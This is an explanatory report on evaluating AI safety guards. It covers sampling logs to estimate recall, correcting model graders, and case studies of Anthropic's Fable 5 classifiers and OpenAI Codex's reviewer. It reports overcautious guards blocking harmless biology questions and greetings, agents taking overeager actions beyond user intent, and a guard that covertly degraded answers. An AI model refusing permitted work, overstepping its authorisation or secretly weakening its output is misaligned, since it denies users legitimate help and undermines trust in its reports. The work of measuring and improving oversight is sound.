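If the guard scores each action, missed violations are likely to be concentrated in a band just below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged actions are in that band and the other 97,500 have lower scores. The random sample of 2,000 actions will include about 40 from the band. Suppose both violations in the sample were among those 40. The reviewers now read another 1,000 actions from the band and find 45 more violations.

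They found 47 violations in the 1,040 actions they read from the band, which implies about 90 in all of the band's 2,000 actions. They found none in the 1,960 lower-scoring actions they read. The estimated recall is 150 / (150 + 90), or about 62%. The table compares this with purely random reviews, treating the 150 true flags as exact.

| Unflagged actions reviewed | Violations found | Estimated recall | Approximate 95% interval |
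| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 at random | 2 | 60% | 29–93% |
| 3,000 at random | 3 | 60% | 34–88% |
| 2,000 at random and 1,000 near the threshold | 47 | 62% | 34–67% |
| 20,000 at random | 20 | 60% | 49–71% |

Reading 1,000 more actions near the threshold narrows the recall interval much more than reading 1,000 more at random, but all of the extra gain comes from lowering the upper end. The reviewers now know that the guard missed at least about 70 violations, which rules out a recall of 90%. The lower end is no better, because 1,960 clean actions are still consistent with as many as 180 violations among the other low-scoring actions. Raising it would take many more reviews of actions that look ordinary.

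Misses have to be estimated separately for the two groups. Pooling them would give 47 violations in 3,000 actions, which implies 1,559 misses and a recall of 9%. The general method is to weight each violation by one divided by its chance of selection. A violation from the band counts as about two, since the reviewers read about half of the band, and one from the low-scoring group would count as about 50. Finding one there would have lowered estimated recall from 62% to 52%.

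Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version of this method at Pinterest. An item is more likely to be selected if it has more views or a higher risk score from other safety models, and the estimate corrects for these unequal chances. In three policy areas, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. In a simulation, it made the interval about 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power concentrated the sample much more heavily on risky items, but it made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few low-scoring items with huge weights dominated the estimate.

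Auto mode's guard outputs only yes or no, but the actions that stage one flagged and stage two cleared form a similar band. In Anthropic's tests, this group included only about 8% of ordinary calls but roughly six in ten of the overeager actions that the guard missed. A reviewer looking for misses should read this group first. Some random review is still necessary, because both stages may miss a violation that the policy's author never thought of.

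### Disagreement between reviewers

Reviewer error could explain both of the violations found in the sample of 2,000. A reviewer who wrongly calls 1 in 1,000 acceptable actions a violation would make about two such errors in a sample of that size. At least two more people should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes very little work when there are only two misses.

That check doesn't help with violations the first reviewer missed. A team can estimate how often this happens by mixing known violations into the queue. It should also mix flagged and unflagged actions and hide the guard's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a model to check recommendations, reports that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which biases human labels towards that verdict. In a log review, this would make the guard look more accurate than it is.

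In a study by Dobi and colleagues, the majority vote of three trained reviewers made fewer errors than a single reviewer on expert-labelled sets for two policy areas. The majority's FPR was 1.9 points lower in one area and 1.3 points lower in the other, and its recall was about 3 points higher in both. A majority vote of three language models had lower recall than the single reviewer in both areas. Its FPR was 2.7 points lower in the first area and 0.6 points higher in the second.

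Reviewers will still disagree about some flags, and the report on a log should include those disagreements. Suppose three reviewers split on 20 of the 200 flags, and the majority judged 12 of the 20 to be violations. The precision is 30% by majority vote, 24% if all the disputed flags count as false positives, and 34% if they all count as violations. The way to narrow that range is to rule on the disputed cases, since reading more flags won't help.

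### Correcting for a model grader's errors

A model can read the whole log, but its errors bias the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. For a grader that looks for violations, it is

true share = (measured share − grader's FPR) / (grader's recall − grader's FPR)

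The team estimates the grader's two error rates on items that people have also labelled. Suppose the grader labels 170 of the 500 flags (34%) as real violations. On the 200 flags that people reviewed, it labelled 90% of the real violations correctly and 10% of the false flags as real. The corrected share is (34 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 30%, which gives 150 real violations.

The correction is much less reliable for the unflagged actions. If the guard missed 100 violations, a grader with a recall of 90% and an FPR of only 1% on these actions would find 90 of them and wrongly report about 994 acceptable actions. The uncorrected count would put the guard's recall at about 12%. With exact error rates, the formula would recover the 100 misses. But an FPR estimated from 20 errors in the 2,000 human-reviewed actions could really be between 0.6% and 1.5%, so the corrected number of misses could be anything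 from below zero to more than 500.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero, an impossible result, because the grader's error rate on one kind of item was estimated from only three labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels, and they advise labelling more of whichever kind of item contributes most to that uncertainty. When violations are rare, that means labelling many acceptable items. Dobi and colleagues normally report uncorrected rates, but apply the correction when the grader's FPR exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when its bias grows large enough to look like a real trend.

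It's usually better to use the grader to find candidates among the unflagged actions. People could read all 1,084 actions it reported and confirm the 90 violations, then check a random sample of the rest for violations the grader missed.

Comparisons between groups, such as the 6.3% and 2.4% in Anthropic's review, are even harder. The error rates below are invented because Anthropic doesn't report checking its grader against human labels for this comparison.

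| Grader's FPR, manual / auto mode | Corrected share, manual | Corrected share, auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% / 2% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 5% / 1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Both rows use an assumed recall of 90%. If the grader makes the same errors in both modes, auto mode looks even better after the correction. If the grader wrongly reports harm more often in manual sessions, the difference between the modes can disappear.

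The grader's error rate may differ between manual and auto mode. In a manual session, the user clicked to approve the harmful action. The grader had to decide whether that counted as asking for it, and Anthropic doesn't explain what it told the grader to do. This question comes up less often in auto mode because the user usually doesn't click to approve actions.

A shared correction can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had models grade two other models' answers to mathematics and biology exam questions. In one subject, applying the same correction to both sets of answers led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. He recommends checking the grader separately for each group before sharing a correction between them. For Claude Code, that would mean having people label some flagged sessions from each mode.

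### Privacy limits on reading logs

The fields that make a log useful can also expose passwords, customer data and private conversations. By default, current versions of Cowork export only metadata, without the text of prompts, answers or tool arguments. According to Anthropic's documentation, the name of the guard's rule is in the same optional category as the tool arguments, so an administrator who keeps the default can count blocks but can't group them by rule or judge whether they were right. The metadata isn't anonymous, because it includes the paths of the folders that users connect and, for customers with Anthropic accounts, their email addresses.

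Clio protects privacy by showing analysts only summaries of clusters. The model leaves private details out of the summaries, the system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another check removes any cluster that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final clusters. But discarding small clusters would also hide a false positive that affected only one small company.

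For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the size limit and the final check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Other operators could similarly give summaries to the people who tune the policy and full records to a few reviewers.

Consent also affects which sessions a review can include. Anthropic's comparison of the two modes included only accounts that had opted in, and the published Clio results exclude business customers. Companies with confidential code and production databases may be especially likely to refuse, even though a mistake in their sessions could do the most damage.

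Deleting old records protects users but prevents the team from testing a new policy on those records. Before deletion, a reviewer can rewrite the most useful cases with invented names and data and add them to the reference set. The team should run the guard on each rewritten case straight away, because changing a file name or destination alone may change the verdict.

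## Claude Fable 5: a guard launched wide and then narrowed

The guard in Claude Code's auto mode reads its rules every time it judges an action, but Anthropic's guards against help with weapons and cyberattacks learn their rules in training. Changing what they flag therefore takes new training data as well as reworded rules. Anthropic made such a change publicly in the summer of 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and narrowed the block two months later.

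### From a constitution to a refusal rate

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic trains these guards. The written policy is a "constitution", a list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The team then works in five steps:

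1. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests writes questions across all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. The team varies these examples, for instance by translating and paraphrasing them, and adds harmless text collected from contractors.
3. It trains one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge answers. The second updates its score with every token and stops the answer once the score crosses a threshold.
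4. It tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that catches the most harmful requests within set limits on false positives. One limit was 5% of single prompts from WildChat.
5. It runs the guard on a sample of real traffic and counts the extra refusals.

An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Nearly all of those refusals must have been mistakes, since few people ask a chatbot about weapons. The team then greatly expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more, and the false-positive rate fell to about 1.74%. Because the team made these changes together, nobody can say how much each one helped, but the team considers the list of allowed content essential.

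A narrower version, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the increase as not statistically significant. The guard also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions, so the average understates the increase a chemist would have seen.

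In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation the method needs. In their final system, a tiny classifier called a linear probe reads the protected model's internal activity as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores gives the verdict. The team ran this system on a month of live traffic in "shadow" mode, which records verdicts without acting on them.

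| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Share of live queries flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier in front of a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe in front of a classifier (final design) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% to compute and gives an "87% drop" in refusals of harmless queries. That drop compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older rate seems to be a share of conversations and the newer one a share of single queries. A guard that flags 0.05% of queries at random will flag about 0.4% of eight-query conversations, so the difference in units could account for the whole drop. Compared with the older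 design in the table, the drop is about 32%.

The 0.05% also covers all queries, not only harmless ones. This error makes little difference, because any correct flags would only make the true false-positive rate lower. More importantly, an average over all traffic shows little about how often scientists are wrongly flagged. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers did, but they give no figure.

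### The launch and the "hello!" reports

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer guards and went only to a few trusted partners. Flagged requests about cybersecurity or biology go to a fallback model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's Codex also uses a fallback for some requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

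Anthropic warned customers that the guards would catch some harmless requests and said the guards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Like Gusto's denial rate, this figure includes correct flags. It is also an average, so the rate for a particular group of users could be much higher. If 4% of sessions were about biology, and the guards flagged all of those and 1% of the rest, the average would be 4.96%. Anthropic's statement would be true even though biologists would get a fallback in every session about biology.

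Users began complaining immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Register, describes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation. He said Claude Code switched to Opus on the first turn of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Another user couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained that the guard treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

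Something other than the greeting probably triggered the guard. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that the guard flagged six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that it was scoring the fixed text that Claude Code sends before the user's message, such as its instructions and tool descriptions. That text can differ between accounts because users connect different tools, which may explain why most people could say hello without trouble. To find the problem, Anthropic would have had to run the guard on complete requests from realistically configured accounts, because a test set of user messages alone, of any size, would not have revealed it.

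An outside team can test a hosted guard, but the results go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an attempt to measure the guard's false-positive rate on harmless exam questions, opens with the caveat that Anthropic can retune the guard on its servers without changing the model. Any published rate should therefore include the test date.

### Flags that users could not see

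One launch guard gave users no notice. It covered requests that seemed to concern developing frontier language models, which Anthropic apparently did not want to assist. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable would still answer these requests, but with deliberately limited effectiveness. Possible methods included altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activity, according to the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), which Claburn quotes. Anthropic estimated that the guard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

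Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the outcry to a statement on page 13 of the system card. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Anthropic had withdrawn it by 11 June. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It explained that a visible guard takes time to build because it has to be robust against probing. It said an invisible guard can have a narrower target, which had let it ship quickly "with very few false positives".

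Users had no way to check that claim. A developer who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the guard had weakened it or Fable had done badly, so they had no error to report. A flagging rate of 0.03% means 300 flags in a million requests, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.03%. But if only 100 of those 300 requests were really about frontier model development, two flags in three were wrong. Only Anthropic could have found out how many were wrong, by reading its own records.

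The complaints about the two kinds of guard also differed. Critics of the invisible guard objected to a rule they had read in a document, whereas Famulare could show a specific error by a visible guard within a day of launch because Claude Code had recorded the switch to Opus. The switch was still easy to overlook. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, Claude Code recorded it in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered.

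According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the API returns the policy area that triggered the guard, such as "cyber", with a short explanation. Developers can use this to count errors by area, but not to find out which rule caused them.

### The redeployment and the safety margin

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It restored access to Fable on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that, in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the specific technique that prompted the controls. It acknowledges that the classifier will also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

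Biology questions also continued to cause fallbacks. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected complaints from the first days of July, including one about a question on mitochondria. The notice users saw described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now" and warned that they might flag safe work.

Anthropic explains this breadth as a safety margin. It deliberately sets the guards to flag requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe pass. Users lose some good answers, but fewer dangerous requests get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier launch.

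After the redeployment, Anthropic also published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should do in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
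| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, security training | Allow |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the activity.

In these announcements, "false positive" covers both harmless requests that the policy deliberately flags and errors by the guard. If Anthropic has decided to accept flags on many harmless scans of public websites, a guard that flags one is working as intended, and only a policy change will prevent the next flag. A guard that flags a greeting, which nobody wanted flagged, has made an error.

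Suppose 1,000 harmless requests fall back in a week. 900 are school biology questions that Anthropic meant to block, and 100 are greetings, résumés and other requests that it meant to allow. Allowing school biology would remove 90% of the harmless fallbacks, even if the classifier applied its policy no more accurately. Correcting all 100 errors would remove only 10%, and most users would hardly notice.

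Anthropic's list blurs this distinction. Anthropic writes that the classifiers "are not intended to block" benign uses such as debugging, then describes any blocks as likely false positives "as part of the safety margin". A flag on a debugging request would then be both contrary to the policy and a known consequence of how Anthropic tuned the guard. This overlap is hard to avoid when a margin comes from a low threshold, because no text specifies which requests fall inside it. A written rule such as "block all questions about viruses for now" is cruder, but a reviewer can check a flag against it.

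A team that uses a safety margin should have reviewers record whether each flagged request was harmless and whether the current policy is meant to flag it anyway. Flags on harmless requests that the policy is meant to allow give the classifier's error rate. The other flags on harmless requests are the downside of the margin, which the policy's author has to justify separately.

### August: 85% fewer biology fallbacks

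On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology guard. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the constitution to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

The update mainly helps clinicians and people with questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now the newer Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

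The 85% fall in fallbacks does not show how much the false-positive rate changed. Fallbacks would fall if Anthropic allowed more kinds of request, if the guard became more lenient towards everything, or if it became better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic says it narrowed the policy and that the classifier now discerns subtler differences. It also says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement gives no recall for either version, so "generally" could mean 99% or 80%.

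The next table uses invented figures to show why this matters. Of 10,000 biology requests, 1,000 are harmful or dual-use and should fall back under the August policy. The other 9,000 should pass. Both possible updates reduce fallbacks by 85%.

| | Launch guard | Update A | Update B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests correctly flagged (of 1,000) | 990 | 980 | 700 |
| Harmless requests flagged (of 9,000) | 8,010 | 370 | 650 |
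| All fallbacks | 9,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Precision | 11% | 73% | 52% |
| FPR | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Recall | 99% | 98% | 70% |

Update B misses 300 requests that it should flag, compared with ten for the launch guard. Update B's precision and FPR are still much better, so publishing only those two measures wouldn't show the increase in missed requests. Users would probably be very happy with either update.

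To show that precision improved without a loss of recall, Anthropic would have to publish:

- results for both versions on the same requests, with labels from biologists who apply the August policy and can't see the guard's verdicts;
- recall for each version, separately for harmful and dual-use requests, including requests that somebody has deliberately disguised;
- precision and the FPR for each version on a random sample of biology traffic, with flags in the safety margin counted separately from errors;
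- the number of requests behind each rate, so that readers can calculate its uncertainty.

An easier check, reviewing a random sample of the requests that the old guard flagged and the new one releases, would catch a large loss of recall. If the new guard flags only requests that the old one also flagged, every newly missed request is in this group. In the example, both updates release 7,650 requests. Ten of them should have stayed blocked under update A, and 290 under update B. A random sample of 300 would contain about 11 bad requests under update B and probably none under update A. Anthropic has the data for this check, because Fable's users must agree to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days.

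The announcement also leaves unclear what was counted to get the 85%. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Suppose a student asks ten biology questions. If the launch guard flags the first, Opus answers all ten. If the new guard flags only the tenth, Opus answers only that one. The student is much better off with the new guard, but each guard has caused one fallback, so a count of fallbacks in live conversations could understate the improvement. Running both guards on the same set of requests would avoid this problem, and Anthropic may have done so, since it refers to its own testing.

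### September and October: a change of policy counted as fewer errors

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as another model released in two forms, with Mythos 5.1 as the less restricted one. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

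Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the change as a 60% reduction in false positives, and says this is partly because Fable may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. In July, Anthropic wanted to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, so flagging such a search was correct then but would be a false positive in September.

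The 60% therefore depends on which policy was used to judge the older guard. Using the September policy would make the improvement look larger. To isolate the classifier's contribution, Anthropic could compare the two guards on everything except requests to find vulnerabilities, since the policy for the rest stayed the same. It could separately report how many flags disappeared because it now allows those requests.

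By mid-October, the guards were still wide in several areas. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, even though Fable can assist with routine tasks. A large fraction of dual-use biology requests still goes to Opus. The guard on frontier model development remains, now with a visible fallback and a narrow list of tasks. The page also confirms that the checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

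According to the same page, when a guard stops a request before any answer appears, Anthropic charges for it if the guard was for biology, distillation (extracting a model's abilities by collecting its output) or model development, but not if it was for cybersecurity. Anthropic's stated reason is that, as of September 2026, its false-positive rates are lowest in the three areas where it charges, but it publishes none of the rates. For biology, this is a striking change since June, but it may depend on how a false positive is defined. If a vaccine researcher's question about a virus falls back, that is a correct flag under the current policy, and the researcher is charged for the request.

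### The case for launching wide

Anthropic argues that misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic, and that its tests showed the model could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial work in biology can also look alike. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. According to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise guard would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The wide guard withheld it only from people asking about the blocked areas, and most of them could still get an answer from Opus.

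Biologists and developers criticized the safeguards. Unutmaz wrote in July, after the redeployment, that Fable was as useless as before. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* connects the anger to a wider dispute over who should control dangerous AI capabilities. Claburn reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had acknowledged on 10 June that the company had made the safeguards too stringent.

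Launching a guard wide is reasonable when a single miss could do enormous harm and a false flag does little. False flags did little harm in the chatbot, where Opus answered automatically. They did more on the API, where a developer who hasn't configured a fallback gets a refusal, and an automated job may stop. The flags on "hello!" were still unjustified, because they added nothing to safety and ordinary testing of complete requests might have prevented them.

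Whether the margin was the right size depends on recall figures that Anthropic hasn't published. In the invented example, the launch guard stops ten more dangerous or dual-use requests than update A, but it also causes 7,640 more fallbacks on harmless requests, or 764 for each extra request stopped. Compared with update B, it stops 290 more and causes 7,360 more needless fallbacks, or about 25 for each. Many people who would accept 25 needless fallbacks to stop one such request would hesitate at 764, unless they thought the request might lead to a weapon.

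A better classifier won't help professional biologists much, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can send the same text. Anthropic makes the same point about cybersecurity, saying that legitimate requests differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. For biology, it has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Claude models with more permissive guards.

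## OpenAI Codex: rerouted requests and changes to a live guard

Four months before Anthropic launched Fable 5, OpenAI had to distinguish attackers' requests from defenders'. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for its coding agent Codex. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, its label for models that could remove the bottlenecks in large-scale attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but added safeguards as a precaution.

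### Flags on requests and strikes on accounts

OpenAI's policy sorts cybersecurity work into three categories. Low-risk dual use is legitimate or educational work that could also help an attacker. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning. The third category covers harmful actions, such as stealing credentials from someone else's system. The guard should flag high-risk dual use and harmful actions.

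As in OpenAI's other safety systems, a fast first tier picks out the relevant content, here anything about cybersecurity. A second tier, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, then categorizes it. *Cyber Safety*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, explains that Codex sends high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic later used the same kind of fallback for Fable. OpenAI also counts flags against the account, and may warn the user, restrict the account's access to the strongest models, or suspend it.

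OpenAI set the first tier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a set that resembles live traffic. It tested the second tier on deliberately difficult items, including borderline cases and some that an earlier version had missed. On prompts, the second tier's recall was 77.8% and its precision 37.1%. On the model's answers, recall was 88.8% and precision 24.1%, so about three in four flags were wrong.

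Like other results on hard test sets, these rates don't predict performance on live traffic, but they reflect OpenAI's deliberate choice to favour recall. OpenAI warned that the guard would sometimes block low-risk work. It also acknowledged that false positives can harm security, since they fill the review queue and can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

### The February rerouting

A week after the launch, a Codex subscriber noticed that the agent had suddenly become slower and felt different. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, the subscriber included a log entry from 12 February that listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. Codex had displayed no notice of the switch. According to OpenAI's documentation, only the latest test version of the command-line program did so, and other versions would follow within days.

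Another user, posting in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, blamed "false triggers about cybersecurity" for locking people out. The post appears to quote an explanation in which OpenAI told users to verify their identity to regain access and promised notices in every version of Codex.

The log entry proves that GPT-5.2 answered, but it doesn't show whether the guard made a mistake, because the subscriber didn't describe the work. OpenAI accepts that the guard may occasionally flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. In its documentation, OpenAI gives no error rate and says only that it expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic". The guard could meet that expectation and still make Codex almost unusable for some people.

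### Why ten flags can be one mistake

Malicious users should collect more flags than innocent ones, but repeated flags on an account are strong evidence only if each one adds new information. Suppose a security engineer spends the month testing her company's login system, and the guard mistakes this work for an attack. It will probably make the same mistake tomorrow, so her tenth flag adds little to the first.

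In this invented example, 10,000 users each send 200 requests a month, all of them acceptable. The guard rarely flags ordinary developers, but wrongly flags 5% of the security engineers' requests. An account loses access to the stronger model after five flags in a month.

| | Other developers | Security engineers | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Requests | 1,980,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
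| FPR | 0.01% | 5% | 0.06% |
| False flags | 198 | 1,000 | 1,198 |
| Accounts restricted | 0 | about 97 | about 97 |

The rule restricts nearly every security engineer, although its overall false-positive rate (FPR) is only 0.06%. Using that rate alone, and assuming every request was equally likely to be falsely flagged, a team would expect the rule to restrict fewer than one innocent account in 40 years.

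Raising the limit to ten flags would still restrict about 55 of the 100 engineers, and would give real attackers more time. If ten attackers joined the 10,000 users and all ten reached the five-flag limit, about 97 of the 107 restricted accounts would belong to innocent people.

The account rule also makes each false flag more disruptive. If only the flagged requests were rerouted, an engineer in this example would lose the stronger model for about ten requests a month. Under the account rule, she loses it for every request after the fifth flag, which arrives after 100 requests on average. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and said in its documentation that it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

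There is a good argument for looking at accounts, though. OpenAI found that serious cyber risk is easier to judge from a whole operation than from single actions. An attacker could split a campaign into steps that each look harmless, and a guard that checks only one request at a time would miss the campaign. This is a reason to read an account's requests together, which can reveal a plan much better than adding up flags.

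OpenAI follows flags with automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, human review. An operator can make such reviews more useful by grouping an account's flags by rule and project before counting them. If a reviewer decides that the login tests are legitimate, the other flags from that project should stop counting as strikes unless the work changes.

OpenAI offers a field that companies building products on the model can use to identify the end user behind each request. Without it, one user's flags could affect everyone who shares the company's account.

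### Notices, error reports and verified access

The simplest remedy is to notify the user. The subscriber on Hacker News got no notice and had to search a technical log to find the cause. The notice should also give a reason that the user can check. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer explanations of safety blocks and a choice of safer follow-up prompts among the new features of version 0.166.0, released on 29 October.

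Codex users can report a wrong flag with `/feedback`. These reports are useful for the reference set but a poor way to estimate error rates. Someone who never notices the fallback won't report it, while one annoyed engineer may report it 30 times. Attackers won't report violations that the guard missed. A team that tunes only on complaints will make its guard steadily more lenient and won't see the violations this lets through. Teams also have to check each report, because a user who did break the policy can call the flag a mistake.

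Some errors can't be corrected from the text alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it.

To address this, OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply for a whole team. Suppose 1 in 50 unverified people who send a certain request intends harm, compared with 1 in 5,000 verified people. Blocking the request would then stop 49 harmless users for every attacker in the first group and 4,999 in the second. A policy could reasonably block the request from unverified users and allow the same text from verified ones.

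Verification doesn't show whether a user has permission to test a given system. OpenAI therefore still monitors verified users and forbids them to steal data, deploy malware or run unauthorised tests. It also admits that some malicious users may pass verification.

Later in the year, OpenAI apparently divided access by type of work. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, an article on a site about Codex, describes one level for defensive work, such as reviewing a company's own code, and another for attacking systems that the user has permission to test. Each level needs separate approval. The type of approval would give the guard more information than a verified name does, but it still wouldn't identify the systems the user may test.

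In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, another forum thread, a customer who pays $2,400 a year objected to showing a government ID and recording a video selfie for verification. The subscriber on Hacker News reported that the rerouting came back after verification, so it may not have helped everyone who completed it.

Verified access is also the wrong remedy for people whose work has nothing to do with security. If the guard flags a developer for restarting a program on their own computer, OpenAI needs to correct the guard, not verify the developer's identity. OpenAI seems to agree, since it says its goal is for very few users to need the programme.

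### The July rollback

Codex has a second guard, Auto-review, which does a different job. OpenAI released it in April, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits the files it can change and blocks network access. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, Auto-review approves or denies it in place of the user, much as the guard in Claude Code's auto mode does.

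In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. The 0.9% it denied is the closest figure to an FPR that Trębacz and colleagues give, but some of those denials may have been correct, because people approve too many actions. Including actions inside the sandbox lowers the denial rate to 0.07% without making the guard more accurate. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted.

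In July, OpenAI apparently changed this reviewer's instructions and then had to change them back. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) dates that release to 9 July. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an article on the same site as the one about access levels, reports that the release contained a new prompt for the reviewer, which is named Guardian in OpenAI's code. According to the article, the reviewer began to treat ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft, and OpenAI restored the old prompt in 0.144.2 on 13 July.

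The article quotes OpenAI's release note, which attributes the rollback to "a prompting regression". The note doesn't mention uploads or false positives, so the article's examples are less certain than the rollback. The article also treats Auto-review and the cybersecurity classifier as one system. It claims that verified access is only for individuals, but OpenAI's documentation contradicts this.

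According to the quoted note, OpenAI restored the reviewer's policy, request format and tool behaviour. Restoring all three was sensible in an emergency, but if they had all changed in one release, OpenAI would have had to test each separately to find the cause.

A set of regression tests can be useful even though, as the article points out, it can't guarantee that a new prompt is better in every case. Uploading code to one's own private repository is one of the most common things a developer does, so if the article's account is right, a test set with a few dozen recorded uploads would probably have exposed the problem.

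### The August defaults

Version 0.146.1, which the article on access levels dates to 5 August, changed when the reviewer has to act. If a user selects a model specialised for cybersecurity, Codex now lets it write only in the project's workspace and requires approval for anything beyond that. Auto-review gives the approval where it is available, and otherwise the user does. An earlier version of the safeguard skipped some company-managed installations because it depended on a workspace setting that those companies could restrict.

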